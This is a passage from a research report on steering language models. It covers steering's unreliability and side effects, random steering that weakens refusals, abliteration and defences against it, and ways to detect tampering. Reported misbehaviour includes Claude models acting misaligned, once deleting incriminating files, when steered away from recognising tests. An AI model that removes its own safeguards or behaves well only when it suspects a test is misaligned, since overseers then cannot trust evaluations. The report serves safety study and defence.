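The best evidence that steering has an advantage over prompting concerns control. Kirk's team compared their vector with prompts asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for matching levels of warmth. Each unit of steering strength changed the warmth score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.83 for the prompts to Claude and 0.78 for those to GPT-4o. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner partway through a conversation, the prompted models' scores moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25,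 although at a higher steering strength than in the four-week experiment. A user who finds a strongly steered chatbot too friendly may therefore be unable to change its manner by asking, as they could with a prompted one.

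## How reliable is steering, and what else does it change?

Kirk's team could make a model warmer or colder in fairly even steps, but many other steering vectors are less reliable. A vector that works well on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. It can also have unintended effects, such as changing whether the model refuses harmful requests.

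### Why a vector can work on average and still backfire

Suppose steering moves seven out of ten answers 2 points in the intended direction and the other three 1 point in the opposite direction. Steering has backfired on 30% of the inputs, but the average shift is still 1.1 points in the intended direction, which looks like a success.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. No type was clearly the best, and vectors from different types often pointed in different directions.

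Averaging is part of the reason. Difference in means gives the average of the differences between paired examples. If those differences all point roughly the same way, the average represents each of them well. If they point in many directions, it represents none of them well. For a large set of differences, each scaled to length 1,

average cosine between a difference and the vector ≈ √(average cosine between two differences)

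If pairs of activation differences have an average cosine similarity of 0.25, each difference has an average similarity of 0.5 with the steering vector made from them. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences agreed more closely. They concluded that steering is unreliable when no single coherent direction represents the behaviour.

A vector can also capture irrelevant patterns in its training examples. If the answer showing the behaviour is usually option A, for instance, the vector may partly represent a preference for the letter A. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, an earlier study from 2024, found that such biases could account for much of a vector's effect on individual inputs. For several concepts, the vectors also stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

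Results vary between models too. *Steering off Course* tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found large differences in how well they worked. Earlier researchers had tried these methods on only a few models.

### Which behaviours respond to steering?

*What Can We Actually Steer?* compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. In a version of the same study titled *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) conclude that steering is good at changing a model's general tendencies but poor at supplying knowledge. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on undesirable behaviours such as deception and manipulation (71.3 to 69.4), but much lower on social roles such as pirate or vegan advocate (67.1 to 88.7). On formatting, steering could make the model use double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt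 at producing capital letters.

Hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy gained the most from steering. The hallucination score was more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. This is a safety concern because these are among the behaviours developers most want to prevent. But the paper's results are inconsistent about which behaviours respond best. In a separate test of different steering strengths, social roles and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits and undesirable behaviours peaked lower.

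Stronger steering increased a behaviour up to a point, then weakened it, while answer quality fell throughout. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted answers. These averages seem to include very strong steering, so they probably overstate the damage from steering at a carefully chosen strength.

Bas and Novak also tried to predict which vectors would work. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well a vector worked (−0.045), whereas Braun's group found that behaviours with better-separated activations were easier to steer. The two results may be compatible, because the averages of the two sets can be far apart even when the individual examples overlap a lot. More training examples did help, because they allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

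*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on a more practical task, summarising conversations, news and scientific papers. It covered 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Steering could change a summary's topic, its sentiment (how positive or negative it sounded) and how easy it was to read. Toxic text was much harder to produce, probably because of safety training, and appeared only at high steering strengths, when the quality of the text was already deteriorating.

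Strong steering also made the models invent facts that fit the steering. This happened more with sentiment than with reading level, so a model steered to sound positive may make up good news. At even higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models withstood strong steering better, but prompting controlled them about as well as steering did. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality.

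### Random steering can weaken refusals

Steering can damage a model's safeguards even when its purpose has nothing to do with safety. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two Falcon families, at sizes from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, all of which the models refused without steering. They added either a random direction or a sparse autoencoder feature to the activations, and another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, counting nonsense as safe.

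Steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The table shows the main tests, each of which used 1,000 directions and all 100 requests.

| Model and type of direction | Average compliance | Directions that broke at least five refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 4.6% | 387 of 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoder features | 4.6% | 353 of 1,000 |
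| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 3.8% | 313 of 1,000 |

Features and random directions led to the same average compliance in the larger test. Korznikov and colleagues say that features can be more dangerous, but their evidence is a single request about making a bomb, on which features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more. Features are still a practical concern because people use them to steer real models. A feature for Portuguese made Llama write in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused.

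Of the 1,000 features, 817 got past at least one refusal, but none worked on every request. The most effective, which represents verbs such as "might" and "could", worked on 35 of the 100 requests. A feature that broke a refusal in one category was usually only slightly more likely than average to break one in another. A developer therefore can't show that a feature is safe by testing it on a few harmful requests. The features' names don't help either, since another of the most effective ones represents lists of options.

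Ordinary steering vectors can cause the same problem. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded substantially more often against models steered to be more compliant or to write in the JSON data format, even though the vectors were made from harmless data. The vectors made the models less likely to begin a response with a refusal, and made their activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones.

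### Wider changes in behaviour and style

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, used 17 datasets to compare five steering methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. For each purpose they measured

effectiveness = (score after steering − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, gives 0.5, because steering achieved half of the possible improvement. They also measured entanglement, or how much steering changed behaviours it was not aimed at.

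Directional ablation with a difference-in-means vector was the most effective method overall, but it had the largest side effects. Siu and colleagues found fairly small changes in reasoning and on TruthfulQA, where earlier researchers had mostly looked for side effects. They found larger changes in sycophancy and in anthropomorphism, a model's tendency to describe itself as if it were human. A developer who checks only a model's abilities could miss these changes.

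Conditional steering usually gave the best compromise, because it greatly reduced entanglement and was only slightly less effective. But it can't prevent side effects in the answers it does steer.

Those side effects are common. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 11 subjects, including attitudes to wealth and to the use of force. A language model then scored 15 features of the writing, such as formality, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present). Steering significantly changed the writing in 424 of 495 tests (86%).

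Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests and contradicted themselves more in 91%. Other changes were less consistent. Formality fell in 46% of tests and rose in 30%, while the use of evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%. According to the paper's conclusion, steered answers use less technical terminology, but its detailed results show changes in both directions. The scores are also imprecise, because the language model that assigned them agreed only moderately with a human on most features.

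Giving less evidence could make a steered model less persuasive, since the most persuasive chatbots seem to rely on providing a lot of information.

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo the changes by adding another vector:

h′ = h + αv + sβw

Here v is the original steering vector, w represents a feature of the writing such as formality, s is +1 to restore the feature or −1 to reduce it, and β is the strength of the correction. The correction returned the feature to its original score in 78% of cases, and the model kept its steered preference in about 93%. Removing something that steering had added was easier than restoring something it had removed. For depth of reasoning, removal succeeded in 96% of cases and restoration in 63%. When people checked 484 of the successful corrections, about a quarter had other defects, most often repetition.

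### How overlapping directions cause side effects

One cause of side effects is that directions overlap. Let u and w be two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 5 units along u gives h′ = h + 5u, and the component along w becomes

w·h′ = w·h + 5(w·u) = w·h + 5 × 0.3 = w·h + 1.5

The person steered only along u, but the component along w also rose by 1.5. Subtracting 5 units along u would lower the component along w by 1.5. If w is the refusal direction, that drop could be enough to stop the model from refusing.

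Steering with u − 0.3w instead of u removes the overlap with w. The new vector's component along w is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so it has no direct effect on w. Its component along u is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, so the intended push is only 9% weaker.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness and measured how often the models answered harmful requests. When the prompts included simple jailbreaks, steering raised this rate by as much as 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by as much as 50 in others. Without jailbreaks, the change was usually less than 15 points.

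A trait's name was a poor predictor of its effect. Steering a model against LGBTQ rights made jailbreaks less successful, because that vector pointed partly along the refusal direction. The same steering also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The table shows, for one of the jailbreaks, how much of the variation between vectors was explained by their cosine similarity with the refusal direction. It also shows how much the average safety effect shrank after the researchers removed the overlap.

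| Model | Variation explained by overlap | Reduction after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88% | 19% |

In every model except the smallest, a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on safety, yet removing the overlap reduced that effect by at most a quarter. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger's group found, so a vector that overlaps with one may overlap with others too. Later layers may also restore the removed component.

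Random directions overlap too little with the refusal direction to explain the results of random steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding 5 units along one would move the activations only about 0.08 units along the other. Even the 30 most harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel* had an average similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues think that steering disrupts the way the model decides to refuse. The vectors they added were large compared with the activations, so later layers may have received values that rarely occur in normal use.

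The discourse study also found almost no overlap at the steered layers, though some appeared in later layers. Overlap is symmetric, but side effects may not be. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steering a Qwen model towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. Cosine similarity can therefore help predict side effects, but a low value doesn't show that steering is safe.

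### What this means for censors and safety teams

A censor needs steering to work however a user words the question. If a vector fails on 10% of wordings, someone who tries five has a 41% chance of getting at least one uncensored answer (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming the failures are independent. A safety team that uses steering to block dangerous requests has the same problem. Stronger steering may catch some of the wordings that get through, but it also makes the model repeat itself, invent facts and refuse harmless questions. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that models will get better at resisting steering as they become more capable, which would make it less useful to both censors and safety teams.

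Unreliability matters less to someone attacking a model's safeguards, because they can keep trying until one attempt works. Korznikov's group also combined random directions that had each made a model comply with the same harmful request. The combination raised compliance with other harmful requests about fourfold on average, and from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3-7B, though it did worse than ordinary random steering in one Qwen model.

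Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards without anyone attacking it. An operator might adjust the model's tone or language, check that it still answers ordinary questions well, and release it. That check would probably find nothing wrong, because random steering at the strength used in the main Llama tests lowered the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by less than one percentage point. Korznikov's group showed how easily this could happen using a public steering service from Goodfire, an interpretability company. With the service's default settings, they strengthened a feature for brand identity, which a business might use to control its writing style. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote a scam email asking for someone's social security number, after first saying that it would not.

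## Can steering be hidden, and can it be detected?

An operator can overlook the side effects of its own steering, and outsiders have even less information. What they can discover depends on how much of the system they can see and whether they have an unaltered copy to compare it with.

### What each person can see

A user of a hosted model sees the text it writes and, on some services, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all its weights, but these are billions of unlabelled numbers, and the downloader can't tell whether anyone has changed them without comparing them to the original file. An auditor who has both files can make that comparison, but it won't show whether a hosted model is being steered at run time, because such steering doesn't change the weights. To see it directly, the auditor would need access to the operator's running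 system.

Neither kind of steering leaves a readable instruction. The operator's software uses a steering vector to change the model's activations between layers, while a weight edit changes some of the numbers in a file that otherwise looks the same.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. Each prompt produces one exact set of activations, so the possible prompts reach only scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost always moves the activations to a point that no prompt reaches. But two different internal states can produce the same text, so the proof doesn't help users detect steering if they see only the answers.

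### What is documented

The best-known case of someone secretly instructing a chatbot to push a viewpoint involved a prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up the "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa for several hours in replies on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process.

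*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three such incidents in 2025, in which X users got a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The company has since published Grok's system prompts (The Decoder, 2025), which helps outsiders check the instructions but would not reveal a steering vector. Users noticed the May change because it showed up in unrelated conversations.

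There is no confirmed case of activation steering being used to secretly change the viewpoint of a public product. The nearest documented case is Claude Fable 5, whose hidden safeguards limited the model's abilities, not its opinions. The public learned about them because Anthropic described them in its system card, which an operator intent on secrecy would not do. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original wording quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the safeguards plausibly contradicted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, under which Claude should make clear when it is not helping as well as it can.

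### Comparing weights with the original

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file it was computed from changes. Comparing hashes can show that two files differ, but it also flags harmless changes, such as converting a model to another format.

A more informative check looks at the pattern of the changes. Abliteration subtracts vvᵀW from a matrix W, so every column of the difference between the original and the edited matrix is a multiple of the same vector v. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measures this with

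E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

where the σ's are the singular values of the difference, which describe how large the change is along each of its main directions, starting with the largest. A pure one-direction edit gives an E of 1, and a change spread evenly over 100 directions gives 0.01. Some harmless fine-tuning also scores high, so Hurtado adds a second measure based on activations:

ρ = gap in the suspect model / gap in the original

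The gap is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured along the original model's refusal direction. An intact model has a ρ near 1, and ρ falls towards 0 as someone removes the model's refusals.

Hurtado tested the two measures on 57 models with their refusals removed and 37 with harmless changes. Together, the measures detected 53 of the 57, with false alarms on about 14% of the harmless ones. The table shows the methods' results on model families that Hurtado left out when setting the thresholds. It includes a scanner from *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) that can also work without the original model.

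| Method | Needs the original? | Edited models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of Hurtado's measures | Yes | 90% | 11% |
| Activations only (ρ) | Yes | 83% | 27% |
| Weights only (E) | Yes | 72% | 11% |
| Messenger's scanner, with the original | Yes | 42% | 20% |
| Messenger's scanner, without the original | No | 35% | 6% |

A false-alarm rate of 11% would be a serious problem for a site that scanned every model. If one model in 500 had its refusals removed, a scan of 100,000 models would catch about 180 of the 200 altered models and flag about 11,000 others by mistake. Hurtado therefore recommends treating a flag as a reason to examine a model more closely, not to reject it.

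A pass doesn't prove that a model is intact either. Hurtado trained one small model that passed the audit while still answering harmful requests. The audit also fails if the supposed original is an altered copy, so the auditor needs a copy that the publisher has authenticated, for example with a signed hash. Hurtado designed the audit to find missing refusals. Its weight measure also responds to many other edits, including ones that add refusals, but the study did not test models edited to avoid a subject or slant their answers.

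Without the original model to compare against, an auditor has to judge whether a model looks normal. Messenger's scanner measures how clearly a model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, in standard deviations. It classified 10 of 14 models correctly. It wrongly passed a fine-tuned Llama model whose activations looked normal, although the model answered nearly all the harmful requests in a test. It also flagged an official Mistral model that nobody had tampered with, because that model had little safety training.

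Messenger reports that the basic scan misses an abliterated Gemma 2 model, but comparison with the original detects it. However, the two models' refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, above the scanner's cut-off of 0.8, so the scanner should not have flagged the model on that measure alone.

An edit usually stays in the weights when someone trains the model further. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering into the weights of five models and then trained them for ordinary purposes. Edits that removed refusals lost an average of 69% of their effect after training on example answers, and 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yet the training reversed an average of only 0.4% of the weight edits. A model can therefore start refusing again while its weights still carry the edit, so comparing weights might reveal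 tampering that a test of its answers would miss.

### Comparing a hosted model with a reference copy

An auditor who can't see a hosted model's weights can still compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Language models choose words partly at random, so two identical models often give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor therefore has to collect many answers from each model and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

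Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave both models 25 prompts and counted the positions at which pairs of answers had the same token. Their measure of distance is

average matches within the reference copy's answers + average matches within the hosted model's answers − 2 × average matches between the two

The measured difference is close to zero if the models are the same. With about ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. It also detected fine-tuning. When Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 hosted versions of Llama models in summer 2024, it flagged 11. False alarms would account for only one or two of these.

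A much cheaper test is possible when a service reveals token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average log-probability of each possible token with its earlier value. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They followed 189 hosted models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None has an official explanation. Two of the companies they asked about earlier changes didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

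If a hosted model has open weights, an auditor can also check its output token by token against a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this method detects heavy compression of the weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

These experiments mostly involved compression, fine-tuning and swapping one model for another. A steering vector that affected every answer would probably show up in the same tests. The tests compare whole answers or probabilities, so they could detect a slant that an audit counting only refusals would miss. But none of them can identify what caused a difference. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest operator's choice of default system prompt or randomness setting can make the right model look like a substitute.

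Conditional steering is harder to find, because the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a vector meant for questions about an election. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing such a test doesn't show how a model responds to prompts outside it. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor who sent 250 requests chosen at random from all traffic would have had about a 7% chance of triggering them at least once.

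Outsiders have no reference copy of a model whose weights are unpublished, such as Anthropic's Claude. They can compare the service with its own earlier behaviour, but that won't reveal steering that was there from the start.

### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

Another approach is to ask the model whether it is being steered. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". To succeed, a model had to report the injection before using the word, so that it could not infer the answer from its own text, and it had to name the concept.

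Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Adding the vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which suggests that it was not just becoming more agreeable. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was the ocean, it denied detecting anything and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

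Other researchers have raised the rate at which models correctly report injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that refusal training suppresses these reports in Gemma 3 27B, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report injected concepts and tested them on concepts absent from the training data.

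| Model | Reported an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, and named the concept | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to report injections | 95.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to report injections | 43.3% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen 2.5 32B reported only 7.9% of injections. Detection also depends on the strength of the vector and the wording of the question. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that an unmodified Gemma 3 27B detected and named 34.7% of injected concepts, with false alarms in 0.3% of trials.

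Researchers disagree about what these reports mean. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model may register only that something is irregular, without representing its own internal state. Consistent with this, one vision-language model reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%. Small models may not detect injections at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made such models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which fully explained their apparent success. A model doesn't need to introspect to work as an alarm, but the alarm is less useful if anything unusual can set it off.

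The trained detectors could also miss vectors unlike those they were trained on. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was at least 64% for vectors close in direction to the difference-in-means training vectors, but below 10% for vectors from methods that gave very different directions.

Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Training also raised Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering. Gemma 2 9B's score on the GSM8K maths test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the training adjustment by a tenth recovered 20 points without reducing detection.

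Users of a hosted model are unlikely to learn much by asking it whether it is being steered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. An operator who wanted to hide steering would also have no reason to train a model to report it. Self-reports are more likely to help developers and auditors who control the model.

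### Steering a model's sense of being tested

Developers already use steering in safety audits, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The model took no misaligned actions, but more than 80% of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test.

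Anthropic then steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. Steering against each direction made the model mention tests less. The rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8% or 9% for some directions and was between 0% and 5% for most. Steering along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.

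| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Awareness of being tested therefore seems to explain some of the model's good behaviour, but probably not most of it. Anthropic could not rule out that the vectors also encoded something about ethics. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic suggested steering might have weakened its reasoning.

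Anthropic has repeated these experiments on newer models. Steering Claude Mythos Preview against test awareness made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the system card. For the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also steered against awareness of being graded, which changed how Mythos 5 communicated during coding tasks. Anthropic says in the card that the model doesn't always mention its awareness of tests, so reading its answers is not enough to measure that awareness. That month, Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

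Steering can also make models more aware that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models towards this awareness and found that they more often mentioned being tested, though the size of the increase varied by model. Such steering could therefore make test results misleading.

If models learn to detect steering, audits that depend on steering will become harder to interpret, because a model might behave differently when it detects an intervention. One alternative is to make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) did this with GPT-5.2, without changing the model's activations, and measured test awareness in three ways. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use, much closer than in traditional tests.

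## What can developers, hosting sites and lawmakers do?

Detecting an edited model doesn't undo the edit. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored an earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it couldn't recall the copies already downloaded or see how people used them.

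A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but users can leave them out. Lasting protection therefore has to be built into the weights, and enough fine-tuning will undo even that. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defences can at best make tampering more burdensome. They also discuss staged release, in which a developer first gives people limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and can strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights.

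### Making refusals harder to remove

Most refusals are short and alike, which may be why one direction accounts for so much of the behaviour. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread refusal across more directions by making refusals longer. They had GPT-4o answer 4,289 harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and an ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three small models on these examples and 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

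They then abliterated both the original and the retrained models. For each model, they chose the direction whose removal stopped the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of the answers coherent.

| Model | Original: refusals before and after the edit | Retrained: refusals before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
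| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The edit also did more damage to two of the retrained models than to their originals. The retrained Llama's score on MMLU fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the original's fell by less than one point, so an attacker would get a less capable and less obedient model.

These effects are large, but the experiment can't show that length caused them. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same requests with ordinary short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from the extra safety training. They also tested only the removal of a single direction. Still, the finding fits Labunets's evidence that more varied openings make refusal harder to remove. Long refusals also make users read several paragraphs to learn that the model won't help them.

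Other defences try to hide the refusal direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a method, AMRA, that replaces the activations that cause refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts the parts of the model that read them, so that the model behaves as before. AMRA raised a refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points in Llama 3 8B. The score rose by 14.70 points in Gemma 2 9B, but that model lost more of its usefulness, and its rate of harmful answers stayed about the same.

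Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, attack the problem at its source. Difference in means finds the refusal direction because harmful and harmless requests produce different activations along it. They measure how different with

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average components along the refusal direction for harmful and harmless requests, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances, which describe how widely the components spread around each average. If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 2, d is 4. If training brings the averages to within 1 of each other, d falls to 0.25. INSEP trains a model to make d small while rewarding it for giving the same refusals and the same ordinary answers as before. The model must still tell harmful requests from harmless ones somehow, but no longer in a way that a simple average reveals.

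### What happens when other people attack the defences?

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it against one or two attacks. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, including their own, against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They also checked whether the defended models still gave usable answers, because a model that writes gibberish will pass a test that only looks for harmful content. Their overall score is

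(1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests) × (share of MMLU score kept)

The table shows part of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and a higher overall score is better. ReFAT and ART both train a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is missing.

| Defence | Harm after difference in means | Harm after Heretic | Overall score |
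|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

AMRA's harm scores are the lowest in the table, but only 54% of its answers were coherent. ReFAT barely helped, although, according to Young, its developers had reported cutting the success rate of such attacks from 53% to 10% in Llama 3 8B. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight models, so a developer can't assume that a defence that worked on one model will work on another.

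INSEP did best overall, averaging 0.80 across the eight models compared with 0.47 for no defence. But the attackers' prompts largely overlapped with the ones used to train it, and nobody in the experiment used step-by-step adjustment to search the defended model for a new refusal direction, as Wollschläger's group has done with ordinary models. The comparison also left out the longer refusals of Abu Shairah's group, so it can't show which approach is better. More fundamentally, Young points out that defences built around hiding a direction may lose their value if attackers stop looking for one, and arbitrary-rank ablation already works without one.

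An attacker can also switch methods. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Two simpler methods, abliteration and writing the start of the model's reply, raised the success rate of attacks from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The researchers proposed adding ART to existing defences, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

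Defences against abliteration have the reverse problem. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model, defended or not, had a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. The most harmful attack was usually fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts paired with harmful answers.

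Such defences may still stop someone who only knows how to run an automatic tool. The benefit is limited, because one skilled person who gets past the defence can share the result with everyone else.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals only exposes what it has learned, so a developer could make sure it never learns the most dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched the training data for terms common in research on dangerous biology. In one version, they deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In another, they used a second filter during the last stage of training to keep documents that the search had flagged by mistake. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

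The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general knowledge but did much worse on questions about the filtered subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of text about it. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for someone who already has the equipment. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle, because collecting it could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars. They used texts on fairly harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and dangerous data may be harder to collect.

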